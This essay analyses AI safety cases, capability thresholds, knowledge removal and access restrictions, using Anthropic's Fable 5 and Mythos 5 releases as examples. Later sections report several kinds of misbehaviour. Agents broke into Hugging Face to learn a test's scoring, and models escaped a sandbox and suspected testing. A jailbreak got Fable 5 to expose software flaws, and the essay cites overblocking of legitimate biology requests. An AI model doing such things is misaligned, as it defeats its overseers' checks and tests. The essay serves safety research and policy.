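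Opus 5 passed the human thresholds on all but two tasks in the suite. Judging by the published scores, the exceptions were forecasting and the compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic therefore stopped treating the suite as evidence that its models fall below the risk threshold, and now reports the scores only for comparison.

As with the Dyno tasks, a pass doesn't show that Opus 5 can replace a researcher, because a researcher also has to decide which problems are worth working on.

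Supporters of general measures can point out that when the narrow tests stopped being informative, Anthropic relied partly on a general measure instead. Alongside its employees' experience and its internal measures, it looked at whether the AECI, its general capability index, showed progress speeding up further.

Saturation is a good reason to replace tests regularly, but a much weaker reason to give up categories. The index avoids saturation only because Anthropic keeps adding harder benchmarks, and a developer can do the same for a narrow test. The harder language-model training task in the table, which starts from already optimised code, separated Opus 5 from Mythos 5 when the easier version no longer did. Anthropic also dropped CyberGym because it was saturated and added two new cyber tests.

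A replacement is harder to find when the missing ability is judgement over many months. Neither a general index nor a short test in one field measures it well, which is probably why Anthropic gives its employees' impressions the most weight. Those employees know the model well, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

### The case for naming the harm

OpenAI's criteria for its categories and the four risks in the EU's code both reflect the view that a safety rule should start from a particular harm. Microsoft leans the same way for the long term. It thinks general benchmarks are the most useful early warning for now, but it plans to shift its screening towards direct tests of the capabilities it names, such as weapons and cyberattack, as those tests improve.

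A test in a particular field connects a score to a harm much more directly than a test of general ability does. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bench-2-CoP* that developers rely heavily on established benchmarks that were not designed to measure the systemic risks in the EU's rules. A high score in competition mathematics might make a model more worrying, but someone would still have to show how an attacker could use that ability and what currently stops them.

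Naming the harm also helps a developer choose safeguards. Anthropic lets ordinary users of Opus 5 search source code for security flaws because this helps programmers repair their software. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, which are harder for people to read and which attackers more often have to work with. A developer could not derive this distinction between source code and compiled programs from a score of 162 on a capability index.

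A limit on general reasoning would also hinder useful science. It would make the model worse for the methanol plant, whereas most scientists would never notice a limit on one kind of virology request.

This last argument is strong against a cap on ability, such as one developers might base on the shared perplexity thresholds that OpenAI's leaders have suggested. It is much weaker against a general threshold that triggers better security, outside testing or a slower release. Those measures help against many different harms, and most users would keep the model's full ability. Someone who steals the weights of a very capable model can use it for any purpose, so a company shouldn't need to identify that purpose before it improves its security.

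### Harms that nobody listed

A list of categories can only include dangers that someone has thought of. Stelling and colleagues, mostly from the AI safety organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattack.

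The scores measure written commitments, so a company might search for new risks more thoroughly than it promises to in its framework. Stelling and colleagues also look for open-ended testing by people trying to discover new risks, which is different from setting a limit on a general index. Their findings support the complaint about fixed categories but don't settle what should supplement those categories.

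*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) also proposes moving beyond static categories. It describes risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how far its effects spread, and covers environmental and geopolitical risks as well as the usual weapons and cyberattacks. This could help a developer notice dangers missing from its list. But the dimensions describe risks rather than the abilities of models, so they don't supply a threshold either.

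General measures can help when no test exists for a task. Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance* presents ADeLe, which uses 18 ability scales, as a way to predict how models will do on unfamiliar tasks. If that works for dangerous tasks, a developer could estimate a model's performance in a new field from the abilities the field requires, but someone would still have to think of the task and describe it.

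Defenders of categories can reply that evaluators can't tell from a general warning where to look. A model that gains five points on an index might have become better at law, chemistry, persuasion or all three. Microsoft looks for unlisted risks more directly, with methods including open-ended adversarial testing, conversations with outside experts and incident monitoring. These seem more likely to reveal a specific danger.

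A general measure could still determine how often to carry out such a search. At the recent pace of about 1.3 AECI points a month, a rule requiring a new search after every five-point gain would lead to one about every four months. If the pace doubled, the searches would come every two months. Under a fixed timetable like Microsoft's six-month minimum, the ability of a company's models could change much more between assessments.

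When a company searches for harms after a large general improvement, it should also revisit those it has already considered and dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, and a much more capable model might be a good reason to reconsider that decision. The index would show only that the evidence behind the decision was old, not that persuasion had become dangerous.

### "No more capable overall"

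Developers also use general ability to argue that a model is safe. In assessing the risk that Opus 5 would act against its developers' intentions, Anthropic first states that the model is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, which the company had already released. It also cites findings that Opus 5 showed no more worrying tendencies and that its ability to hide its actions gave no new cause for concern. Anthropic used a similar comparison with Mythos 5 to decide that Opus 5 needed only automated tests for chemical and biological risk.

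The inference is that if a new model is no more capable overall than a released one, it is no more dangerous. This holds only if danger in a category never rises without a rise in overall ability. It would fail, for example, if one model could be better than another at designing viruses while being equal or worse overall.

Any average score can stay the same while a model becomes more dangerous. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the total score combines ten equally weighted abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. A model could lose 20 points in mathematics and gain 20 in general knowledge without changing its total. If the new knowledge were about pathogens, the model could be more dangerous. The paper describes current AI systems as far better than people at some tasks but narrower overall, so such uneven profiles are a practical concern.

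Anthropic's own models provide a more concrete counterexample. Opus 5 has the highest AECI score the company had measured by July 2026, above Mythos Preview's. Yet Mythos Preview did better than Opus 5 on the Firefox exploits and on AISI's simulated industrial plant. If Anthropic had released Opus 5 first, it could have truthfully said that Mythos Preview was no more capable overall, but anyone who inferred from this that Mythos Preview was no more dangerous would have overlooked its greater skill at exploitation.

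Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have nearly the same index score, but their results on the AI research suite differ by task. Opus 5 clearly beat Mythos 5 on the harder language-model training task and lost to it on the forecasting and compiler tasks. Which model is more dangerous depends on which of these abilities matters to the threat.

Measurement error adds another difficulty. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are less than a point apart on the AECI, but each score is uncertain by four or five points either way. If the errors were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about 5 points in Mythos 5's favour to about 7 points in Opus 5's, and 7 points is roughly five months of progress at the recent pace. The errors probably aren't independent, since the two scores share many benchmarks, so the real interval may be narrower. Even so, finding no clear difference between the models doesn't show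 that they are equal.

Inferring that a model is safe because a more capable one is safe is most reasonable when the two are closely related. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that the most capable one is safe, and applies similar protections to a smaller one, it has a fairly good case that the smaller one is safe too. The smaller model has probably learned from much the same data and is likely to be less capable at almost everything. The case weakens if the company then gives the smaller model extra training in one field, connects it to new tools or makes its safeguards easier to get around.

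The EU's code has a much stricter version of the same inference. A developer can skip some requirements, such as outside testing, by treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but it must make the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on the relevant benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin, although the developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would make the risk materially greater.

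Requiring every relevant score to be equal or lower prevents an average from hiding a gain in one dangerous skill. Opus 5 might meet this condition for cyberattack, since it scored below Mythos 5 on Anthropic's main cyber tests. The condition would be harder to meet for biology, because Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the virology test in July, and Anthropic would have had to argue that this gain was too small to matter. The code also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error, so overlapping intervals on a general index would not be enough.

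## When is a missing capability enough to call a model safe?

A missing capability is enough to call a model safe only if the model would still lack it after someone had retrained it, given it documents and connected it to other software. A developer can argue this fairly convincingly when a model is far too weak overall to do the harm. The argument is much harder to make for a frontier model that lacks only one field's knowledge, because the model could read the missing facts on the web and perhaps work some of them out. Anthropic has instead kept dangerous abilities in its strongest models and restricted who can use them, but those restrictions stop working if someone else gets the weights.

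### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument for releasing an AI system. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if it ran unmonitored with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that it would behave well even though it could do serious harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from one argument to the next in this order as models become more capable.

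An inability argument usually starts with a red team, a group of people who look for ways to cause harm with an AI system. They list possible strategies, and for each one they design a proxy task, a safe exercise that the system should be able to do if it can carry out the real strategy. They then train the system on examples of people doing the exercises. If it still fails them, the developer concludes that it can't carry out the strategies either.

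*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattack, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability. For example, a developer would test whether the model lets someone without technical training attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. For each step of the argument, the developer records the assumptions behind it and the facts that would defeat it. Goemans and colleagues observed that developers already relied largely on inability arguments, often without stating them.

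*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually need other arguments because their models would cross the capability thresholds. This has partly happened. Anthropic treats Opus 5 and Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it can't argue that they are unable to help with known weapons and has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

When a developer has removed knowledge from a model, the inability argument needs roughly these premises:

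Premise 1: The developer's list of harms is complete.

Premise 2: The tests would have revealed a dangerous ability if the model had one.

Premise 3: The removal lasts.

Premise 4: The model cannot reconstruct what is missing.

Premise 5: Tools, users and other models do not supply it.

Conclusion: The model cannot do serious harm, even if someone tries to make it.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If someone is 90% sure of each of the five premises, and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 59% sure that all five are true. To be 99% sure of all five, they would need to be about 99.8% sure of each. If any premise is false, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily follow.

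### How strong the evidence is

A developer could use hazard-analysis methods from other branches of engineering to show that its list of harms is complete, and ask outsiders, including governments, to check the result. Goemans and colleagues concede that testers can't list forms of cyberattack that nobody has seen before. They propose watching for these after release, with a plan for responding and revising the safety case. That seems sensible, but it is no longer a pure inability argument, because it also relies on the developer's ability to step in. The current evidence for completeness is weak, since Stelling and colleagues found that most companies commit to very little searching for unknown risks in their frameworks.

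Goemans and colleagues shorten the list of ways to do harm by starting with the easiest. A model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This reasoning works well for a model that is weak at everything, but less well for one with uneven abilities. A model could be poor at guiding a novice through laboratory work and still be useful to a team of experts who need help with a design.

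The tests are more likely to reveal an ability if the testers have trained the model to use it. Clymer and colleagues warn that the tests could still miss the ability, because the model might be able to succeed by a method the training examples didn't include, or the training might fail for technical reasons. A very advanced model might resist the training. People also find better ways to use a model after its release, as they did with chain-of-thought prompting.

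Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. A model that can do one-hour tasks is more than five doublings in task length away from that threshold, while a model that can do 20-hour tasks is only one doubling away. Better prompting or software could plausibly provide one doubling, but probably not five. Many older and smaller models have a wide margin. For frontier models, the margin is often narrow or unknown, because the tests have saturated.

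Frontier models may also recognise tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. This makes a poor result somewhat weaker evidence of inability, though it doesn't show that the models hide their abilities.

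To show that a removed capability stays removed, a developer would have to let a skilled team try to restore it with the data and computing power a real attacker might have. Existing experiments suggest that the effect of leaving material out of training lasts much longer than that of unlearning, but they used models far smaller than today's frontier models. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model that keeps learning after its release could also infer missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. A developer can check for this and reset the model if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights. Its safety claim then has to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

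The evidence on whether models can reconstruct missing knowledge is mixed. Measured facts are probably much harder for a model to recover than software flaws, and nobody appears to have tested a frontier model trained without any data from a whole field.

A model may also have a worrying ability that never depended on the removed facts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train its models for Dyno's task on viral shells. The Mythos models still outperformed specialised protein models, using only biological reasoning. They had presumably read a lot of biology, so this isn't an example of reconstruction. But deleting facts about dangerous viruses would probably leave much of this skill intact, and Anthropic cites the skill as a reason for concern.

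The claim that nobody will supply the missing knowledge is the weakest of the five. Even small filtered models could use a passage that contained the answer. A developer could try to control everything the model reads, but that would be a restriction on its use. Or the developer could show that the model stays harmless when given all the relevant literature, but then there would have been little reason to remove that literature from its training.

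### Two hypothetical cases

Suppose a small company trains a seven-billion-parameter model on data without dangerous biology, then publishes the weights. Suppose also that a large developer filters a frontier model's training data in the same way, but keeps the weights private and offers the model online with a search engine and a computer for running code.

| Premise | Small open-weight model | Frontier model online |
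|---|---|---|
| The list of harms is complete | Plausible if the model is weak at everything | Doubtful |
| The tests would reveal the ability | Fairly strong if testers also retrain the model | Weak where tests have saturated |
| The removal lasts | Fails first | Holds while the developer controls the weights and any retraining |
| The model cannot reconstruct the knowledge | Plausible because it reasons poorly | Unknown for biology, doubtful for cyber |
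| Nobody supplies the knowledge | Weak, but the model can do little with a stack of papers | Fails first |

The company should ask what an unfiltered version of the small model could do. If that version would also be harmless, the model is safe because it is weak, and the filter adds little. If the unfiltered version would be dangerous, someone with enough data and computing power could restore the missing biology knowledge and share the result. The company could make this difficult, but it couldn't withdraw the model if someone succeeded.

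A user could also give the small model a paper without retraining it. But a model this weak could do little more than answer questions about the paper, so this would probably do less damage than restoring its knowledge of the whole field.

The search engine weakens the safety argument for the frontier model, because the model can find a paper on the missing biology within seconds and reason well enough to use it. If the developer had also tried to remove cyber skills, the argument might fail even without the search engine. The model could try things on its computer and learn from the errors, and Opus 5 became good at finding flaws without deliberate cyber training.

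Unlike the small company, the online developer can act after release by screening search results, watching for misuse and shutting down accounts. If it relies on these measures, it is making a control argument, and the filtered training data is at most one part of that argument.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic used restrictions of this kind when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 is open to the public. Mythos 5 went first, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to the cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for repairing important software. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber ones in place.

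On Fable 5, separate AI classifiers look for requests in these fields. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they check everything the model reads, including uploaded files and search results. This partly deals with the problem of someone supplying dangerous text. When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable Opus model answers it by default and the app tells the user about the switch. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they have turned on model switching.

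At launch, Opus 4.8 answered all the blocked requests. Since July, Opus 5 has answered those about biology, while Opus 4.8 still answers those about cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement in November. By then, organisations could apply for access to Mythos through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences.

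This arrangement still depends partly on an inability argument about the substitute model. When Anthropic switched blocked biology requests to Opus 5, the users affected got more capable answers than before. Anthropic justified the choice partly by Opus 5's limitations in long, autonomous research, where the company expects AI to pose the greatest biological risk. Much of the published evidence for those limitations comes from the protein-design campaign, in which Opus 5 had only two runs. Opus 5 also has its own safeguards, so the decision doesn't depend entirely on those runs.

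### How well the restrictions hold

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had outsiders spend more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would let a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none, although the UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques completely. It tries to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can catch the people using them.

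Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how a flaw could be exploited. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

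Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a general rule of recalling models over a single narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases.

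Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but its comparison with weaker models is the right kind of evidence, because a bypass is serious if it gives people a dangerous ability they couldn't easily get elsewhere. The episode also shows an advantage of restricting a model over removing knowledge from one whose weights are public. Anthropic took the model offline, repaired the safeguard and put the model back online in less than three weeks.

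A different advantage of removal is that rewording a prompt can't make a model recall a fact it really lacks. A classifier has to recognise dangerous requests every time, while a good filter only has to work once, during training. This advantage is much smaller when the user can supply the fact.

### What each approach costs ordinary users

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. At launch, it reported that less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. Anthropic counted sessions and Artificial Analysis counted test tasks, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

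The restrictions affect biologists most. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development, because the classifiers block a large share of questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its tests, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. In November, Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests and 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, as well as penetration testing, in which security workers attack a system with its owner's permission.

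An unapproved vaccine researcher may therefore gain little from the knowledge Anthropic kept in the model. But Anthropic can narrow a classifier within weeks, and it can give an approved researcher the full model. If it had removed the knowledge, it would have had to retrain the model or maintain a second version to do either. Restriction also reduces privacy, since Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for misuse.

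### If someone steals or publishes the weights

The classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief who copied only the weights would get the model without them. Anthropic concedes that a determined and highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe that such attackers are currently prioritizing this.

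A stolen copy of a model lacks the same knowledge as the original, at least at first. This would probably hinder a small group more than a state, which could afford to retrain the model and might already employ the experts it needed. Clymer and colleagues require secure weights for any control argument, so a developer that plans to publish its weights can't use such an argument.

### Models that exceed their instructions

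Removing a model's knowledge of one field is also a poor safeguard against it doing things nobody asked it to do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, apparently to find out how the test was scored, according to METR's investigation. Removing their knowledge of virology would not have prevented this, because the attack depended on software skills and the agents' readiness to go beyond the test.

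Removing the agents' cyber skills might have prevented that attack, but it would also have made them worse at repairing software. It wouldn't have made them more willing to stay within their instructions. An agent with no hacking skill could still delete files it had permission to change, or mislead the person supervising it.

A developer can sometimes reduce a model's misbehaviour without reducing its ability. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 is also the best of the three at cybersecurity. Some of the improvement may not be real, because Mythos 5.2 suspected more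 often that it was being tested, but misbehaviour clearly doesn't have to rise with ability.

### Removal as one layer

Defenders of removal don't have to claim that it is sufficient. Clymer and colleagues list it among the control measures and conclude that developers must combine it with other arguments, because many harmful strategies don't depend on particular facts. But they think it could remain useful for very capable models. For example, some cyberattacks may be impossible without knowing certain details of the target's operating system, however well the attacker reasons.

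The value of removing dangerous knowledge from a model depends on what other protections remain. Suppose restrictions stop 98 of every 100 attempts at misuse that would otherwise succeed, and the missing knowledge stops half of the rest. While the model is online, removal prevents one success. If someone steals the weights and the restrictions disappear, it prevents 50. These numbers are invented, and retraining the stolen model would reduce the 50, but they illustrate why removal can add little protection to an online model and still be worthwhile in case of theft.

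Removing knowledge of a whole field is one of the few protections a developer can build into an open-weight model itself. A user can switch off a separate classifier immediately, but restoring the missing knowledge takes data, computing power and some skill, which may stop many people who would otherwise misuse the model. Before publishing, the developer should restore the knowledge in a private copy and test it. If the copy is dangerous, the published model is safe only as long as nobody else restores that knowledge.
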